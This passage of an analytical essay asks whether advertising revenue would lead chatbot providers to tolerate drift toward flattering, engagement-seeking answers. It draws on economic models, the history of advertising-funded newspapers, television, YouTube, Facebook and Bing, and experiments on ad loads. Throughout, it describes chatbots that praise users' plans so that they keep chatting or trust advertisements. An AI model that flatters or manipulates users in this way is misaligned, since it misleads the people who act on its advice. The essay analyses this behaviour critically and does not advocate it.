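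Zhang and colleagues reach a more comforting conclusion about competition. Their provider decides, for each question from a free user, whether to show an advertisement with the answer. Answers without advertisements build up the user's good experience, which keeps her active and eventually leads her to subscribe. Advertisements bring in money at once but wear down her willingness to stay, although they can also annoy her into subscribing sooner. The best policy is a cutoff rule, under which the provider shows the advertisement if

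expected advertising revenue now ≥ discounted future value lost by showing it

Computing the answer costs the same with or without an advertisement, so that cost doesn't affect the immediate comparison. Suppose an advertisement brings in 3 cents if the user engages with the answer, which she does 90% of the time. Its expected revenue is then 2.7 cents. If showing it reduces the provider's expected future revenue from her by 2 cents, the provider shows it. If one more good answer would persuade her to buy a $20 subscription, the future loss could be many dollars, and the provider leaves the advertisement out.

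The cutoff moves toward ad-free answers when users are more sensitive to advertisements, an ad-free answer adds more to their experience, or rival chatbots improve. In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, a provider that always showed advertisements earned money early but lost users and gained subscribers slowly. Switching to ad-free answers later did not produce the same gains as offering them from the start.

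Zhang and colleagues and Ichihashi and Kim reach different conclusions about competition because the companies in the first model choose how much to advertise, while those in the second choose how addictive to make their product. Users can see advertisements and mostly dislike them, so they may switch to a rival that shows fewer. An addictive feature draws users' attention away from rivals, which gives competing companies a reason to add one. Strong competition could therefore give ChatGPT's users fewer advertisements but more flattery.

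The reassuring result also rests on generous assumptions. One is that better rivals widen the long-run advantage of ad-free answers, which builds part of the conclusion into the model. Another is that only ad-free answers add to a user's good experience, although a useful answer remains useful with a labelled advertisement underneath it. The model also assumes that experience grows whenever the user engages with an ad-free reply, whether or not the reply is honest, so a flattering answer she enjoyed would bring her closer to subscribing, as a candid one would.

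*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar trade-off for apps in general. Each piece of content earns some revenue and, separately, raises or lowers the user's satisfaction, which determines how likely she is to come back. The model also includes friction, which makes a user who has stopped using the app harder to win back than an active one is to keep. More friction lowers the app's revenue, but it can raise engagement because the app then gains more from keeping her satisfied. One of the paper's examples of low friction is a phone app that can send notifications. By this logic, a chatbot that can easily call people back loses less by disappointing them. Satisfaction here is again whatever the user feels, so an app could raise it with praise.

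### Whether advertising pays for better answers

Correcting drift takes staff time and computing, so it is partly an investment in quality. Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, ask how advertising changes a company's willingness to make such investments. In their model, a monopoly platform serves consumers who differ in how much they care about quality, and those who care more also mind advertisements more. The platform cannot tell these consumers apart, so it offers plans with different content, advertisements and prices, and lets each consumer choose.

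Any improvement to the cheap plan tempts customers on the expensive plan to switch down, so the platform has to lower the expensive plan's price to keep them. These customers gain because the platform cannot tell how much they would pay, and economists call this gain an information rent.

Advertising further weakens a platform's incentive to improve quality. As advertisements become more profitable, the platform widens cheap access to reach people who would pay little or nothing. Customers who would have paid more then keep more of the value that higher quality adds, so the platform earns less from each improvement and invests less. Ichihashi and colleagues prove this for any platform that chooses its own mix of sales and advertising, provided that serving one more person costs nothing.

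Their simplest example has one item and one advertisement that annoys nobody. Consumers' taste for quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and providing a quality level of x costs 0.1x². Solving it for several levels of advertising revenue gives:

| Advertising revenue per person | Quality | Share of consumers served | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (subscription only) | 1.25 | 50% | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 1.22 | 58% | 0.51 |
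| 0.37 | 1.11 | 67% | 0.37 |
| Above 0.37 | 0 | 100% | Free |

Quality is highest under subscription, somewhat lower in the hybrid, and lowest when the platform stops charging and relies on advertising alone. The sudden drop in the last row depends on the example, since quality can fall smoothly with other distributions of taste. The small differences among the first three rows matter more for a company like OpenAI, which gets most of its income from paying customers.

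Economic models reach different conclusions about hybrid platforms. Ichihashi and colleagues, who include Doh-Shin Jeon, report that a 2023 paper by Jay Pil Choi and Jeon found that a purely ad-funded platform favours advertisers while a hybrid one favours consumers. All consumers in that earlier model are alike, so the platform has no expensive plan whose buyers might switch to a cheaper one. Ichihashi and colleagues' newer model better fits OpenAI, which sells Go with advertisements and Plus without them.

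The assumption that one more user costs nothing fits chatbots poorly, because every reply takes computing. When Ichihashi and colleagues add a cost of provision in a supplementary example, quality first rises with advertising revenue and then falls. With such a cost added to the example in the table, quality starts to fall when advertising revenue per user reaches the cost of serving that user. Below that point, advertising covers only part of the cost of each user, and more advertising revenue strengthens the incentive to improve quality. If ChatGPT's advertisements still earn less than its free messages cost, as their low income per message suggests, more advertising revenue could for now give OpenAI more reason to invest in quality.

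Better content may also make advertisements more valuable. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) make this effect central to their model of a monopoly chatbot provider in *Monetizing Intelligence*, and report that Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim allow for it in an extension. In Ji, Xu and Feng's model, the provider chooses the quality, advertising intensity and price of every plan. Advertisements make answers less useful because sponsors may sway the advice, users may trust it less, or users may withhold details they don't want advertisers to have. Part of the advertising revenue grows with the quality of the answers, and the rest does not.

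Under pure subscription in this model, the half of consumers who value quality least get no useful service, since selling to them would cost too much in lower prices for everyone above. Advertising changes that. In one of the paper's illustrations, a full load of advertisements destroys 60 percent of an answer's usefulness. The formulas then divide consumers, from those who value quality least to those who value it most, as follows:

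| Share of consumers | What they get | Compared with pure subscription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 25% | No useful service | No change |
| Next 42% | Useful service with a full load of advertisements | Better off |
| Next 18% | Better service with fewer advertisements | Worse off |
| Top 15% | The best service without advertisements | Worse off |

A quarter of all consumers get useful service that they would otherwise have gone without. The top group is worse off because the provider can charge it more for the same service, now that the middle plans have become worse and downgrading is less attractive. The price for the most demanding customer rises by about 5 percent.

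If better answers did not increase advertising revenue, the lower half would again get no useful service. The benefit to poorer or less interested users therefore depends on a link that nobody has firmly measured. Ji and colleagues point out that Google and Microsoft use the content of AI conversations to match advertisements to people, but acknowledge that this does not show that better service makes advertising more valuable.

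They also consider a regulator's cap on advertising. In one example, total consumer benefit is 0.032 with no limit, 0.042 under a complete ban, and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of a full advertising load. The cap does best because it reduces the damage to answers while leaving enough revenue to pay for quality. But the example assumes that a full load destroys 90 percent of an answer's usefulness, which seems far too high for a labelled advertisement below the text and closer to the effect of a sponsor distorting the advice itself. When some consumers still get no useful service, as in the table above, slightly capping unrestricted advertising lowers total consumer benefit. The example shows that a cap can benefit consumers more than a ban, but it is little evidence of whether one would do so for ChatGPT.

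Cheaper computing helps users in this model. The provider raises quality, and because advertisements now detract from a more valuable service, it shows fewer of them and extends ad-free service to more people. In one numerical case, halving the cost of quality still raises total advertising revenue by about 3.6 percent. The invented comparison in the previous section suggested the opposite effect on users, since cheaper messages weakened a flat-fee provider's reason to prefer short conversations. The results differ because that comparison treated extra messages as padding, whereas Ji and colleagues treat extra computing as better answers.

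The definition of quality matters just as much for flattery. In both papers, quality is whatever users value when they choose a plan, so correcting drift raises quality only if the candle seller prefers the cautious answer. If she prefers the praise, then praise counts as quality, and the ranking in the first of the two tables implies that the subscription company, which invests most in what its customers want, would have the strongest reason to flatter them.

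### Users who trust advertisements too much

In *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025) model a firm that sells one product and advertises it on an entertainment platform. The platform can charge users, show them advertisements, or both. Advertisements carry real information about whether the product suits a particular person, but they sometimes make an unsuitable product look right. The model centers on naive users, who underestimate how often this happens, while sophisticated users allow for it.

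Suppose the product suits 30 people in 100, and the advertisement makes it look right to all 30 and to 28 of the other 70. A sophisticated user among these 58 puts the chance that it suits her at 30 in 58, or about 52 percent. A naive user among them takes the advertisement at face value, puts the chance at 100 percent, and will pay accordingly.

When the platform must choose between advertising and subscription, it chooses advertising if naive users' beliefs are inaccurate enough. It shows so many advertisements that sophisticated users stay away. Naive users buy too much and end up worse off than if the platform had never existed. Sophisticated users also lose, because the firm exploits the inflated demand by raising its price for everyone.

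Offering both ad-funded and subscription plans increases the harm, because the platform can put naive users on a plan full of advertisements and charge sophisticated users a subscription. Competition between platforms only partly reduces the harm, because naive users overvalue the advertisements that harm them. If these users learn from disappointing purchases, the harm shrinks but does not disappear. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a tax on digital advertising revenue can improve consumer welfare.

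This model assumes that time on the platform is fixed, so flattery cannot lengthen a session, and that users misjudge products rather than the platform itself. It therefore cannot show whether a provider would tolerate engagement drift. But the platform is more likely to choose advertising when advertisements are more misleading, which suggests another way drift could be profitable.

Flattery might also raise what advertisers pay per message, though this is conjecture and none of these papers tests it. A woman who has just read that her candle business is a courageous idea may be readier to believe that an expensive wax melter is right for her. Advertisers would then pay more to appear beside the flattering answer, even if she wrote no more messages than before. In the invented comparison, an increase in advertising income from 3 to 3.3 cents a message would raise the monthly margin on an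 ad-funded user from $4.00 to $4.60, a larger gain than the one from 20 extra messages. Counting messages could therefore miss part of what drift is worth to an advertising business.

### Drift that nobody chose

In nearly all of these models, a company picks a level of addictiveness, quality or advertising and knows what effect it will have. But engagement drift can build up over several updates without anyone choosing it.

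Kleinberg and colleagues come closest to modeling tolerance of drift. Their platform adjusts its content based on session lengths and can reach a harmful value of p unintentionally. But the model has no point at which the platform discovers this and must decide whether to go back. None of the seven models includes that decision, so none distinguishes tolerating drift from drifting unintentionally.

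Reversing a change also differs from never making it, because by the time a provider discovers the change, its users may have grown used to the new behaviour and may complain or leave when it disappears. Ichihashi and Kim include habit in their model, where past use raises the amount of attention a consumer later needs for the same satisfaction, but their platforms set addictiveness once and never revise it. A model of drift would need to include habit and also let platforms revise addictiveness over time.

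The provider would also have to decide to look for drift. Suppose a thorough test for flattery costs $1 million, the provider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its chatbot has drifted, and correcting the drift would save it $10 million in lost trust and legal trouble. The test is then worth $3 million on average, more than it costs, so the provider should run it. If correcting the drift would instead lose the provider money, and it cares only about money, the test is worth nothing to it at any price, because it would ignore the result. A written record that it knew about the drift could even hurt it later in court. Outsiders investigating an ad-funded provider that reasoned this way would find no overruled internal warning, because the provider would never have run the test.

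## What happened to newspapers, broadcasting and social media funded by advertising

The economic models leave out what happens when a company notices that its product has changed for the worse and decides whether to change it back. Media history has several examples. In each case below, a company let a number that tracked its sales shape its product.

| Case | What the company sold | What it measured | What drifted | Correction |
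| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York penny papers, from 1833 | Cheap news to readers, and readers to advertisers | Copies sold | More crime and scandal, some invented stories | Rivals exposed some inventions |
| American network television | Viewers' time to advertisers | Audience size | Programmes leaned toward light comedy | Pay channels offered an alternative |
| YouTube | Viewers' time to advertisers | Clicks, then watch time, then survey ratings as well | Misleading titles, later conspiracy videos | YouTube changed the measure several times |
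| Facebook | Users' attention to advertisers | Time spent, then comments and shares | Angrier posts | Partial and slow |
| Web search | Clicks to advertisers | Searches, clicks and return visits | Disputed | Depends on the measure |
| Netflix | Monthly access, and advertisements since 2022 | Hours viewed and cancellations | Features that prolong viewing | Viewers can switch some of them off |

### The penny press

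Benjamin Day founded the New York *Sun* in 1833 and charged one cent a copy, when the city's political and business papers cost six. Those papers relied on yearly subscriptions, and many also had party funding or government printing contracts. Day had newsboys sell single copies in the street. The University of Illinois Library's *American Newspapers, 1800-1860* explains that the penny papers depended more on advertising, and that their advertising revenue followed circulation.

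In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) estimate that the paper alone for one four-page copy of the *New York Times* in 1851 cost about a cent, which was all the reader paid. Advertisers therefore had to cover most of the other costs, and they paid more for larger circulations. In 1880, the earliest year for which the study had advertising rates, an extra 10,000 copies of circulation was associated with a 28 percent higher rate.

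The *Sun* attracted readers with short reports from the police courts about drunkenness, theft and violence, and its rivals copied them. In August 1835 it ran a series claiming that the astronomer John Herschel had seen blue goats and bat-winged people on the moon. According to the University of Illinois Library, the paper's circulation nearly doubled. American Heritage reports that the *Sun* already claimed 15,000 copies a day that summer. If the paper's own figure was right, a near doubling would mean almost 30,000.

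The *Journal of Commerce*, a competitor, exposed the New York *Sun*'s 1835 hoax about astronomical discoveries. The *Sun* never admitted it, according to The Lost Museum Archive's *"Great Astronomical Discoveries," New-York Sun, 1835*. The *Sun* and its main rival, James Gordon Bennett's *Herald*, also attacked each other's errors in print. This rough form of correction worked only because anyone in New York could buy the same paper. ChatGPT's rivals can't check its answers this way because they can't read its conversations with users.

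Sensational coverage didn't guarantee profit either. As many as 35 penny papers opened in New York during the 1830s, and only the *Sun* and the *Herald* lasted the decade. Horace Greeley's *Tribune*, which tried to make the cheap newspaper respectable, charged two cents and still needed support from the Whig party, which expected something in return.

### Advertising and freedom from political parties

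For most of the 19th century, American newspapers were openly tied to a political party. A party could reward its papers with public money, because city councils chose which papers were paid to print new laws. In 1888, Brooklyn's rules capped this spending at $100,000 (about $1.5 million in 2000 dollars), shared among four partisan papers. In return, the papers backed the party's decisions and kept quiet about its scandals.

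Gentzkow and colleagues found that 11 percent of daily papers in large American cities called themselves independent in 1870, and 62 percent did in 1920. The 1920 figure is 40 percent without papers that described themselves as "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". The tone of newspapers also changed. In the 1850s they used the word "slander" about a twelfth as often as the neutral word "January", and by the 1920s only a thirtieth as often.

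Their model of an editor's choice is short enough to work through. An editor has a story that would hurt the party supporting the paper. If he prints it, C extra people buy a copy. Each copy brings in a from advertisers and costs c to print. He therefore prints the story if

C × (a − c) > value of the party's favours

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story a political party wants suppressed would attract 10,000 extra readers, each worth 3 cents to advertisers, and that each copy costs 1 cent to print. Printing the story would earn the newspaper $200, so a favour from the party worth $300 would be enough to make the editor drop the story. If advertisers paid 5 cents per reader, the story would earn $400 and the editor would print it.

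Advertising makes the paper more honest here because readers want the story. If the story would drive away 10,000 loyal partisans, C would be negative, and the rise in advertising rates would double the loss from printing it, from $200 to $400. Advertising strengthens the incentive to give the audience what it wants. Its effect on a chatbot depends on whether people come back for candid answers or pleasant ones, so the press case alone cannot show whether advertising would make a chatbot more candid.

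The timing fits the model but does not distinguish the effect of advertising from other causes. Advertising rose from 50 percent of newspaper income in 1880 to 64 percent in 1910, while paper became cheaper, cities grew and more newspapers competed. Gentzkow and colleagues say they cannot separate these causes. Growth in city populations alone would predict about a third of the rise in independent papers' share of circulation.

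*Newspapers and Parties* (Petrova, 2009) came closer to isolating the effect of advertising. Petrova used an advertising agency's directories to compare local advertising rates with the declared politics of 7,319 American newspapers from 1880 to 1885. Papers were 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to be independent where rates were one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between places. The pattern was similar among new papers, which had no old ties to a party. Rising rates accounted for about a third of the small growth in independent papers in her sample between 1881 and 1886.

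Independent papers might have attracted more advertising, rather than advertising making papers independent, so Petrova looked for something that changed advertising rates but had nothing to do with politics. In 1873 somebody painted an advertisement for a patent medicine on a rock near Niagara Falls, and the scandal led towns to restrict outdoor advertising, which gave businesses more reason to advertise in newspapers. In Massachusetts, where she collected the local rules, papers were also more likely to be independent where these restrictions predicted higher advertising rates. The estimated effect, 44 to 73 percentage points, is too large to take literally, but it has the same sign. The journal version, Petrova (2011), adds evidence from the exact timing of large changes in rates.

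Petrova also found limits to the effect. Papers in county capitals, where parties had more printing contracts to hand out, were less often independent even though advertising rates there were higher. During those years, 280 papers left a party and 259 joined one. Among weekly papers, which made up about 90 percent of the sample, the independent ones had smaller circulations than the partisan ones. The editors of independent papers may have preferred to print what they liked once advertising brought in enough money to let them, whereas in the formula the editor prints the truth to win readers.

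Independence from a party also did not guarantee accuracy. When the Crédit Mobilier bribery scandal broke in 1872, newspapers with larger circulations generally reported more of the facts. The great exception was Bennett's *Herald*, the most successful heir of the penny press. It was independent of the parties, but Gentzkow and colleagues describe it as remarkably uninformative for a paper with so many readers. Party papers still hid stories fifty years later. Three Republican papers printed nothing about the Teapot Dome oil leases for more than two weeks after the news came out in 1922.

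France offers a cleaner test of how newspapers respond to losing advertising revenue. French television began to carry advertisements in 1968, which hurt national newspapers much more than local ones, since local shops had little use for national television. Angelucci and Cagé (2019), in *Newspapers in Times of Low Advertising Revenues*, compared the two groups from 1960 to 1974 and found that the national papers cut back on content that takes a lot of reporting. Relative to local papers, their advertising revenue fell 17 percent and the number of journalists they employed fell 11 percent, according to *The Newspaper Ad Collapse* (2016), Naked Capitalism's repost of Angelucci and Cagé's VoxEU column. The national papers also lowered the price of a subscription relative to that of a newsstand copy.

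This is the best evidence from these cases that advertising can pay for quality. But it is evidence about the size of a newsroom, and engagement drift is a change in what the newsroom aims to do. OpenAI could spend advertising money on a more capable model and still train it to please users.

### Broadcasting

In the early 1950s a single company often paid for a whole American television programme and put its name in the title, as in *The Colgate Comedy Hour*. An hour-long show cost its sponsor about $35,000 in 1952 and $90,000 by the end of the decade. Few sponsors could afford that alone, so the networks took control of the programmes and sold advertising time to several companies, one or two minutes at a time. The networks were now selling advertisers an audience, and ratings measured its size.

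Selling audiences by size pushes channels toward the same kind of programme. Suppose there are three channels, and 78 viewers in 100 want comedy while 22 want serious drama. If all three show comedy, each gets 26 viewers. A channel that switched to drama would get 22, so none switches. If four channels all showed comedy, each would get 19.5 viewers, and one would gain by switching to drama.

A pay channel can make drama profitable sooner, because it can charge viewers more for programmes they want more. An advertiser pays the same for a viewer who loves the programme as for one who has left the set on. If advertisers pay $5 a month for each regular viewer, a comedy channel with 26 viewers earns $130. A channel that charges 22 drama lovers $10 each earns $220.

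Advertisers cared about the programmes around their messages as well as the size of the audience. Brown and Cavazos, in *Empirical Aspects of Advertiser Preferences and Program Content of Network Television*, found that advertisers in the American networks' autumn 1995 season paid a premium for situation comedies and got a discount on news and police programmes. The journal version, *Why is This Show so Dumb?*, adds that the subscription channel HBO responded by making the darker and more difficult programmes that the networks avoided.

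For chatbots, how much advertisers pay for tone may matter more than how similar programmes are. If advertisers pay extra for a cheerful setting, an encouraging answer could earn more than a worrying one of the same length. This gives only a little support to the previous section's conjecture that flattery might raise advertising income per message, because the study covers a single season and a viewer waiting for the next scene is in a different position from a woman shopping for wax.

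The television networks did not correct themselves. Viewers who wanted a different kind of drama got it from HBO, which was funded by subscriptions. Anthropic's refusal to run advertisements could similarly give chatbot users an alternative, provided that people who want candid answers know they want them. HBO's customers could see how its dramas differed from the networks', but a person comparing chatbots may well think the more flattering one has better judgment.

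### YouTube's changing measures

YouTube kept its advertisers while changing what it optimized. Its recommendations at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, so a video gained little from a click if the viewer left after ten seconds. That August, it told video makers that viewers were so far clicking less and watching more.

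The change lost YouTube some clicks but corrected a fault. It also suited the business, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. YouTube aimed for a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and announced in February 2017 that it had reached that total.

Watch time was flawed too, because it also rewards the moreishness that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models video makers who compete for recommendations and can put effort into quality, tricks, or both. Tricks take less effort but annoy viewers, who will skip a video with too many of them, so a maker who uses more tricks must also offer more quality to keep them watching. The model predicts that better posts will contain more tricks, and the researchers found this pattern in a set of Twitter posts. Similarly, a provider that looks for flattery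 only in its chatbot's poor answers may miss most of it.

YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos. Cristos Goodrow, one of its vice-presidents of engineering, described the method in September 2021. Viewers give some videos one to five stars, and the company counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of people who were not asked. In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false cures or a flat earth. Goodrow also wrote that when the company demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by half a percent over two and a half months.

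That last figure comes from a company defending itself, and it covers one kind of video. But if it is right, YouTube would have lost money by leaving the tabloid videos alone, so a firm can overestimate what a correction will cost.

Surveys work less well against sycophancy than against clickbait. Someone who clicks on a video with a misleading title knows within a minute that it misled her. But the candle seller would give the autumn answer five stars, and many other people would do the same when a chatbot had just praised them. A chatbot provider that copied YouTube's surveys would therefore collect more of the ratings that caused the drift.

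### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between people, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. On 31 January he told investors that changes made during the previous quarter, including showing fewer viral videos, had already reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so the reduction averaged around two minutes each.

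Facebook had apparently chosen to reduce engagement, and its income did not obviously suffer. Advertising revenue that quarter was $12.8 billion, 48 percent more than a year earlier. Facebook showed only 4 percent more advertisements, but their average price rose by 43 percent. Nobody outside the company knows what revenue would have been without the cut, and a business growing that fast can afford to give up some revenue. Still, this is a clear example of an advertising company publicly reducing engagement.

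In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal documents about Facebook's new ranking, copied by Frances Haugen, a former product manager. An early version of the formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and thirty for a substantial comment. People comment at length when they are angry, so the formula favored posts that provoked anger. One Polish party told Facebook that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative.

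Facebook's researchers warned that the formula was spreading misinformation and hostility, especially through long chains of reshares. In the spring of 2020, the company removed part of the formula's effect on political and health posts. According to an internal note from that April, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the fix if it would materially reduce the interactions the formula counted. The company replied to the *Journal* that social divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

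Facebook's weighting of the "angry" reaction is a similar example on a smaller scale. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021, from the same documents, that an "angry" reaction had once counted for five likes, and that Facebook reduced its weight in steps until it reached zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less violent content. Staff had argued for years about a trade-off between reducing such content and keeping users active, but the company's data scientists found no drop in activity.

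Facebook's case comes closest of those here to tolerating drift as defined at the start. The company had internal warnings and a possible remedy, but held back to protect a measure of engagement. The documents do not establish that advertising was the reason. They describe a worry that people were commenting and posting less and might eventually leave. A social network funded by subscriptions would have had the same worry, because people would not pay for a network where their friends had stopped talking.

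Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman disagree, arguing that advertising makes a social network answer only to advertisers and shareholders, and that it neglects safety as a result. Zuckerman has some relevant experience, having worked at an early web company that tried dozens of other ways to earn money before settling on advertisements. But their argument requires a comparison with a large network funded in another way, which they do not make.

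### Search and Netflix

In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Proserpio and Wilbur quote this passage and note that Google earned $72.5 billion from advertising in the last quarter of 2024.

Brin and Page feared biased results, which is a different problem from long sessions. A search advertiser normally pays for a click. If the candle seller types "glass jars wholesale" and clicks on a supplier after ten seconds, Google earns as much as it would after ten minutes. Page said in 2004 that he wanted to get people out of Google and to the right place as fast as possible, which was compatible with making money. Searchers may even want to see advertisements. Proserpio and Wilbur cite research in which people used a search engine less when it showed fewer of them, whereas interrupting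 a programme with an advertisement drives some of the audience away.

Search companies still have a short-term incentive to tolerate poor results, as an accident at Microsoft shows. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and colleagues at the company described a bug in an experiment that gave some Bing users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per person by more than 30 percent, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked useful by comparison. Microsoft understood that such results would be disastrous in the long run. Its researchers recommended tracking how often people returned to Bing and treating fewer searches per task as a good sign.

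Microsoft would have kept the bug if it had relied on a two-week revenue test. Bing was also a small rival of Google, and its users could leave easily. When an American court ruled in August 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, the judge cited a 2020 Google study indicating that the company could make its results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Competition seems to help correct such declines in quality, though *Addictive Platforms* showed that it can also worsen them.

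Netflix pursued viewing time before it carried advertisements, which makes it harder to blame advertising for that pursuit. It began playing the next episode automatically in 2012, when nearly all of its income came from flat monthly fees. In 2015 Reed Hastings, then its chief executive, promised that the service would not carry advertisements, and it carried none until 2022. In January 2019 Netflix told shareholders that it served about 100 million hours a day to American television screens, roughly a tenth of all viewing on them, and that it competed with the video game *Fortnite* more than with HBO.

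Netflix had a reason to care about hours watched, because people who watch a lot tend not to cancel and streaming one more episode costs very little. A chatbot message probably costs more, as a share of what the customer pays, than an extra hour of streaming, so a subscription chatbot has somewhat more reason than Netflix to let people stop.

According to Proserpio and Wilbur, Netflix earned $1.45 billion from advertising in 2024, more than double the year before. Amazon's Jeff Bezos once called advertising the price of an unremarkable product but later changed his mind. Proserpio and Wilbur conclude that successful platforms tend to eventually sell advertising, whatever they promised early on. If they are right, a subscription chatbot's present incentives are a weak guide to its incentives in ten years.

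### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Drift should be easier to correct in a chatbot than in a feed in one respect. A feed only ranks what other people have posted. When Facebook changed its formula, millions of writers, parties and publishers adapted to it, and each of them then had a reason to resist a change back. A chatbot's provider can withdraw a bad version in a day without asking any publishers, and it can't blame anyone else for the text because the chatbot writes its own answers.

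A feed can flatter the candle seller only by finding an existing post that happens to suit her. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it can praise her particular plan and then do the same for the next person's. Its drift therefore affects the advice an individual acts on, whereas Facebook's drift made the conversation around its users angrier.

Social media feeds and chatbots also earn advertising money differently. A feed shows an advertisement between posts every few seconds of scrolling, so longer use reliably means more advertisements. Advertisers pay ChatGPT for clicks and sales, which makes its advertising more like search's than Facebook's, though a format like Google's "multi-turn ads" would make it more like Facebook's.

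People also bring tasks to a chatbot. Somebody who wants a spreadsheet formula will notice if it fails, and padding the answer with compliments would only waste her time. For these uses, as with Bing, quick success brings people back. But others ask for an opinion on a marriage, a manuscript or a business, where nothing on the screen will show that the answer was wrong. Social media is a much better analogy for these conversations. A provider's average figures would mix the two kinds of use.

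Experimentation has become faster in every medium since Day's newsboys. A newspaper editor learned each evening how many copies he had sold, but not which story had sold them. *Attention is all they need* (González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2024) traces the trade in attention from 19th-century newspapers to platforms that use A/B tests to increase engagement. Chatbot companies have the same methods as these platforms, so the slow pace at which newspapers changed is no reason to expect chatbots to change slowly.

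Finally, outsiders can see much less of what happens on a chatbot than on social media. In March 2017, large advertisers withdrew from YouTube after newspapers found the companies' advertisements running beside extremist videos, and YouTube tightened its rules within weeks. The journalists could document the problem by playing the videos and taking screenshots. Advertisers are unlikely to protest in the same way about chatbots flattering users, because each conversation is private and appearing beside a compliment doesn't embarrass a brand.

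### What a few famous cases cannot show

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample. Suppose 40% of advertising-funded media companies leave a harmful change in place, and so do 40% of subscription-funded ones. A historian who picks five scandals from the advertising-funded companies will find tolerated drift in all five, but she can't conclude from them that these companies tolerate drift more often than subscription-funded ones.

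A fair test would compare companies that differ only in how they earn their money. The studies of Petrova's towns and the French newspapers come closest, and both found that advertising did some good, but they measured party ties and reporting effort. Nobody has compared as carefully how quickly advertising and subscription companies repair a product that has become too good at keeping people using it. The cases also can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because they span nearly two centuries of different technology and law. Facebook in 2018 had little in common with the *Sun* beyond its source of income.

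The evidence is also lopsided. The public knows about Facebook's internal warnings because Haugen copied thousands of pages, and about Google's study because the government sued. No comparable collection of internal documents from Netflix has become public. Its engineers may have argued about automatic playback as Facebook's did about angry reactions, and lost for the same reasons.

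## Experiments on what advertising does to users and to answers

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing, such as the number of advertisements people see, and leave the rest alone. This avoids the main weakness of the historical cases. None of the experiments below compares a chatbot funded by advertisers with the same chatbot funded by subscribers, but they measure some of the quantities for which the earlier calculations used invented values, such as how much usage falls when a company removes something harmful.

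### How much people mind advertisements

In the University of Warwick working paper *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) measured what people do when Facebook's advertisements disappear. Between June and December 2024 they recruited 1,810 American users, who installed a browser extension. For the first six weeks, the extension only recorded their activity. It then hid nearly all advertisements from one randomly chosen group. For another group, it replaced advertisements with ones Facebook had chosen for other people, so this group saw as many advertisements as before but less suitable ones. Each group had its own control group.

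Advertisements had made up about one item in eight. Hiding them cut the amount of advertising people saw per unit of use (the ad load) by 82 percent. Over the next six weeks, people looked at 9 percent more posts and comments and spent 6 percent more time on Facebook, or about 39 extra seconds a day. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the increase in time was too small to rule out chance. It was clearer in two other analyses that limited the influence of a few very heavy users.

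Economists express this kind of response as an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in time ÷ percentage change in ad load = 6 ÷ (−82) ≈ −0.07

One of the alternative analyses gives −0.16, which is still small. The sample included only desktop Facebook users who answered a recruitment advertisement, so participants may be unusually tolerant of advertising. However, the paper cites a nine-year experiment that removed advertisements for a random 0.5 percent of all Facebook users, on phones as well as computers, and found an elasticity of about the same size.

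If chatbot users are as tolerant of advertising as the people in the experiment, an ad-funded provider could raise its income more easily by showing more advertisements than by flattering users. With an elasticity of −0.07, doubling the ad load would cut time spent by about 7 percent and raise total advertising views by 86 percent. Drift would have to keep people chatting 86 percent longer to produce as many extra views. This is a rough extrapolation, because the experiment only removed advertisements, and advertisers might pay less per view if there were more views.

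But a higher ad load would also make drift more profitable. If each message in the invented comparison brought in 6 cents instead of 3, the 20 extra messages would add $1 a month in profit instead of 40 cents.

Seeing badly matched advertisements affected people more than seeing no advertisements. The group that saw advertisements chosen for other people clicked on fewer of them and spent 13 percent less time on Facebook over 19 weeks. A company therefore has good reason to learn what its users like. A chatbot provider could learn this from the notes its software keeps on each user, which are also a source of drift.

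### Why users might prefer to pay with attention

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then used their results to simulate a Facebook with a subscription fee and no advertisements. Profits were about the same under both models, but advertising produced more consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product minus what they give up for it. People react much more strongly to a price than to advertisements, so a subscription drives away many who would have benefited from the service.

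For example, suppose five people value a month's access at $2, $4, $6, $10 and $15, and serving them costs nothing. If the company has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at $10, when two people subscribe and it collects $20. Their surplus is $5, all of it going to the person who would have paid $15. Suppose the company instead makes access free and shows advertisements that earn it $4 per person and annoy each person as much as losing $1 would. It still collects $20, but all five people use the service and their surplus is $32.

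Users in the simulation could also choose between free access with advertisements and a paid version without them. About 17 percent chose to pay, and this barely changed the totals.

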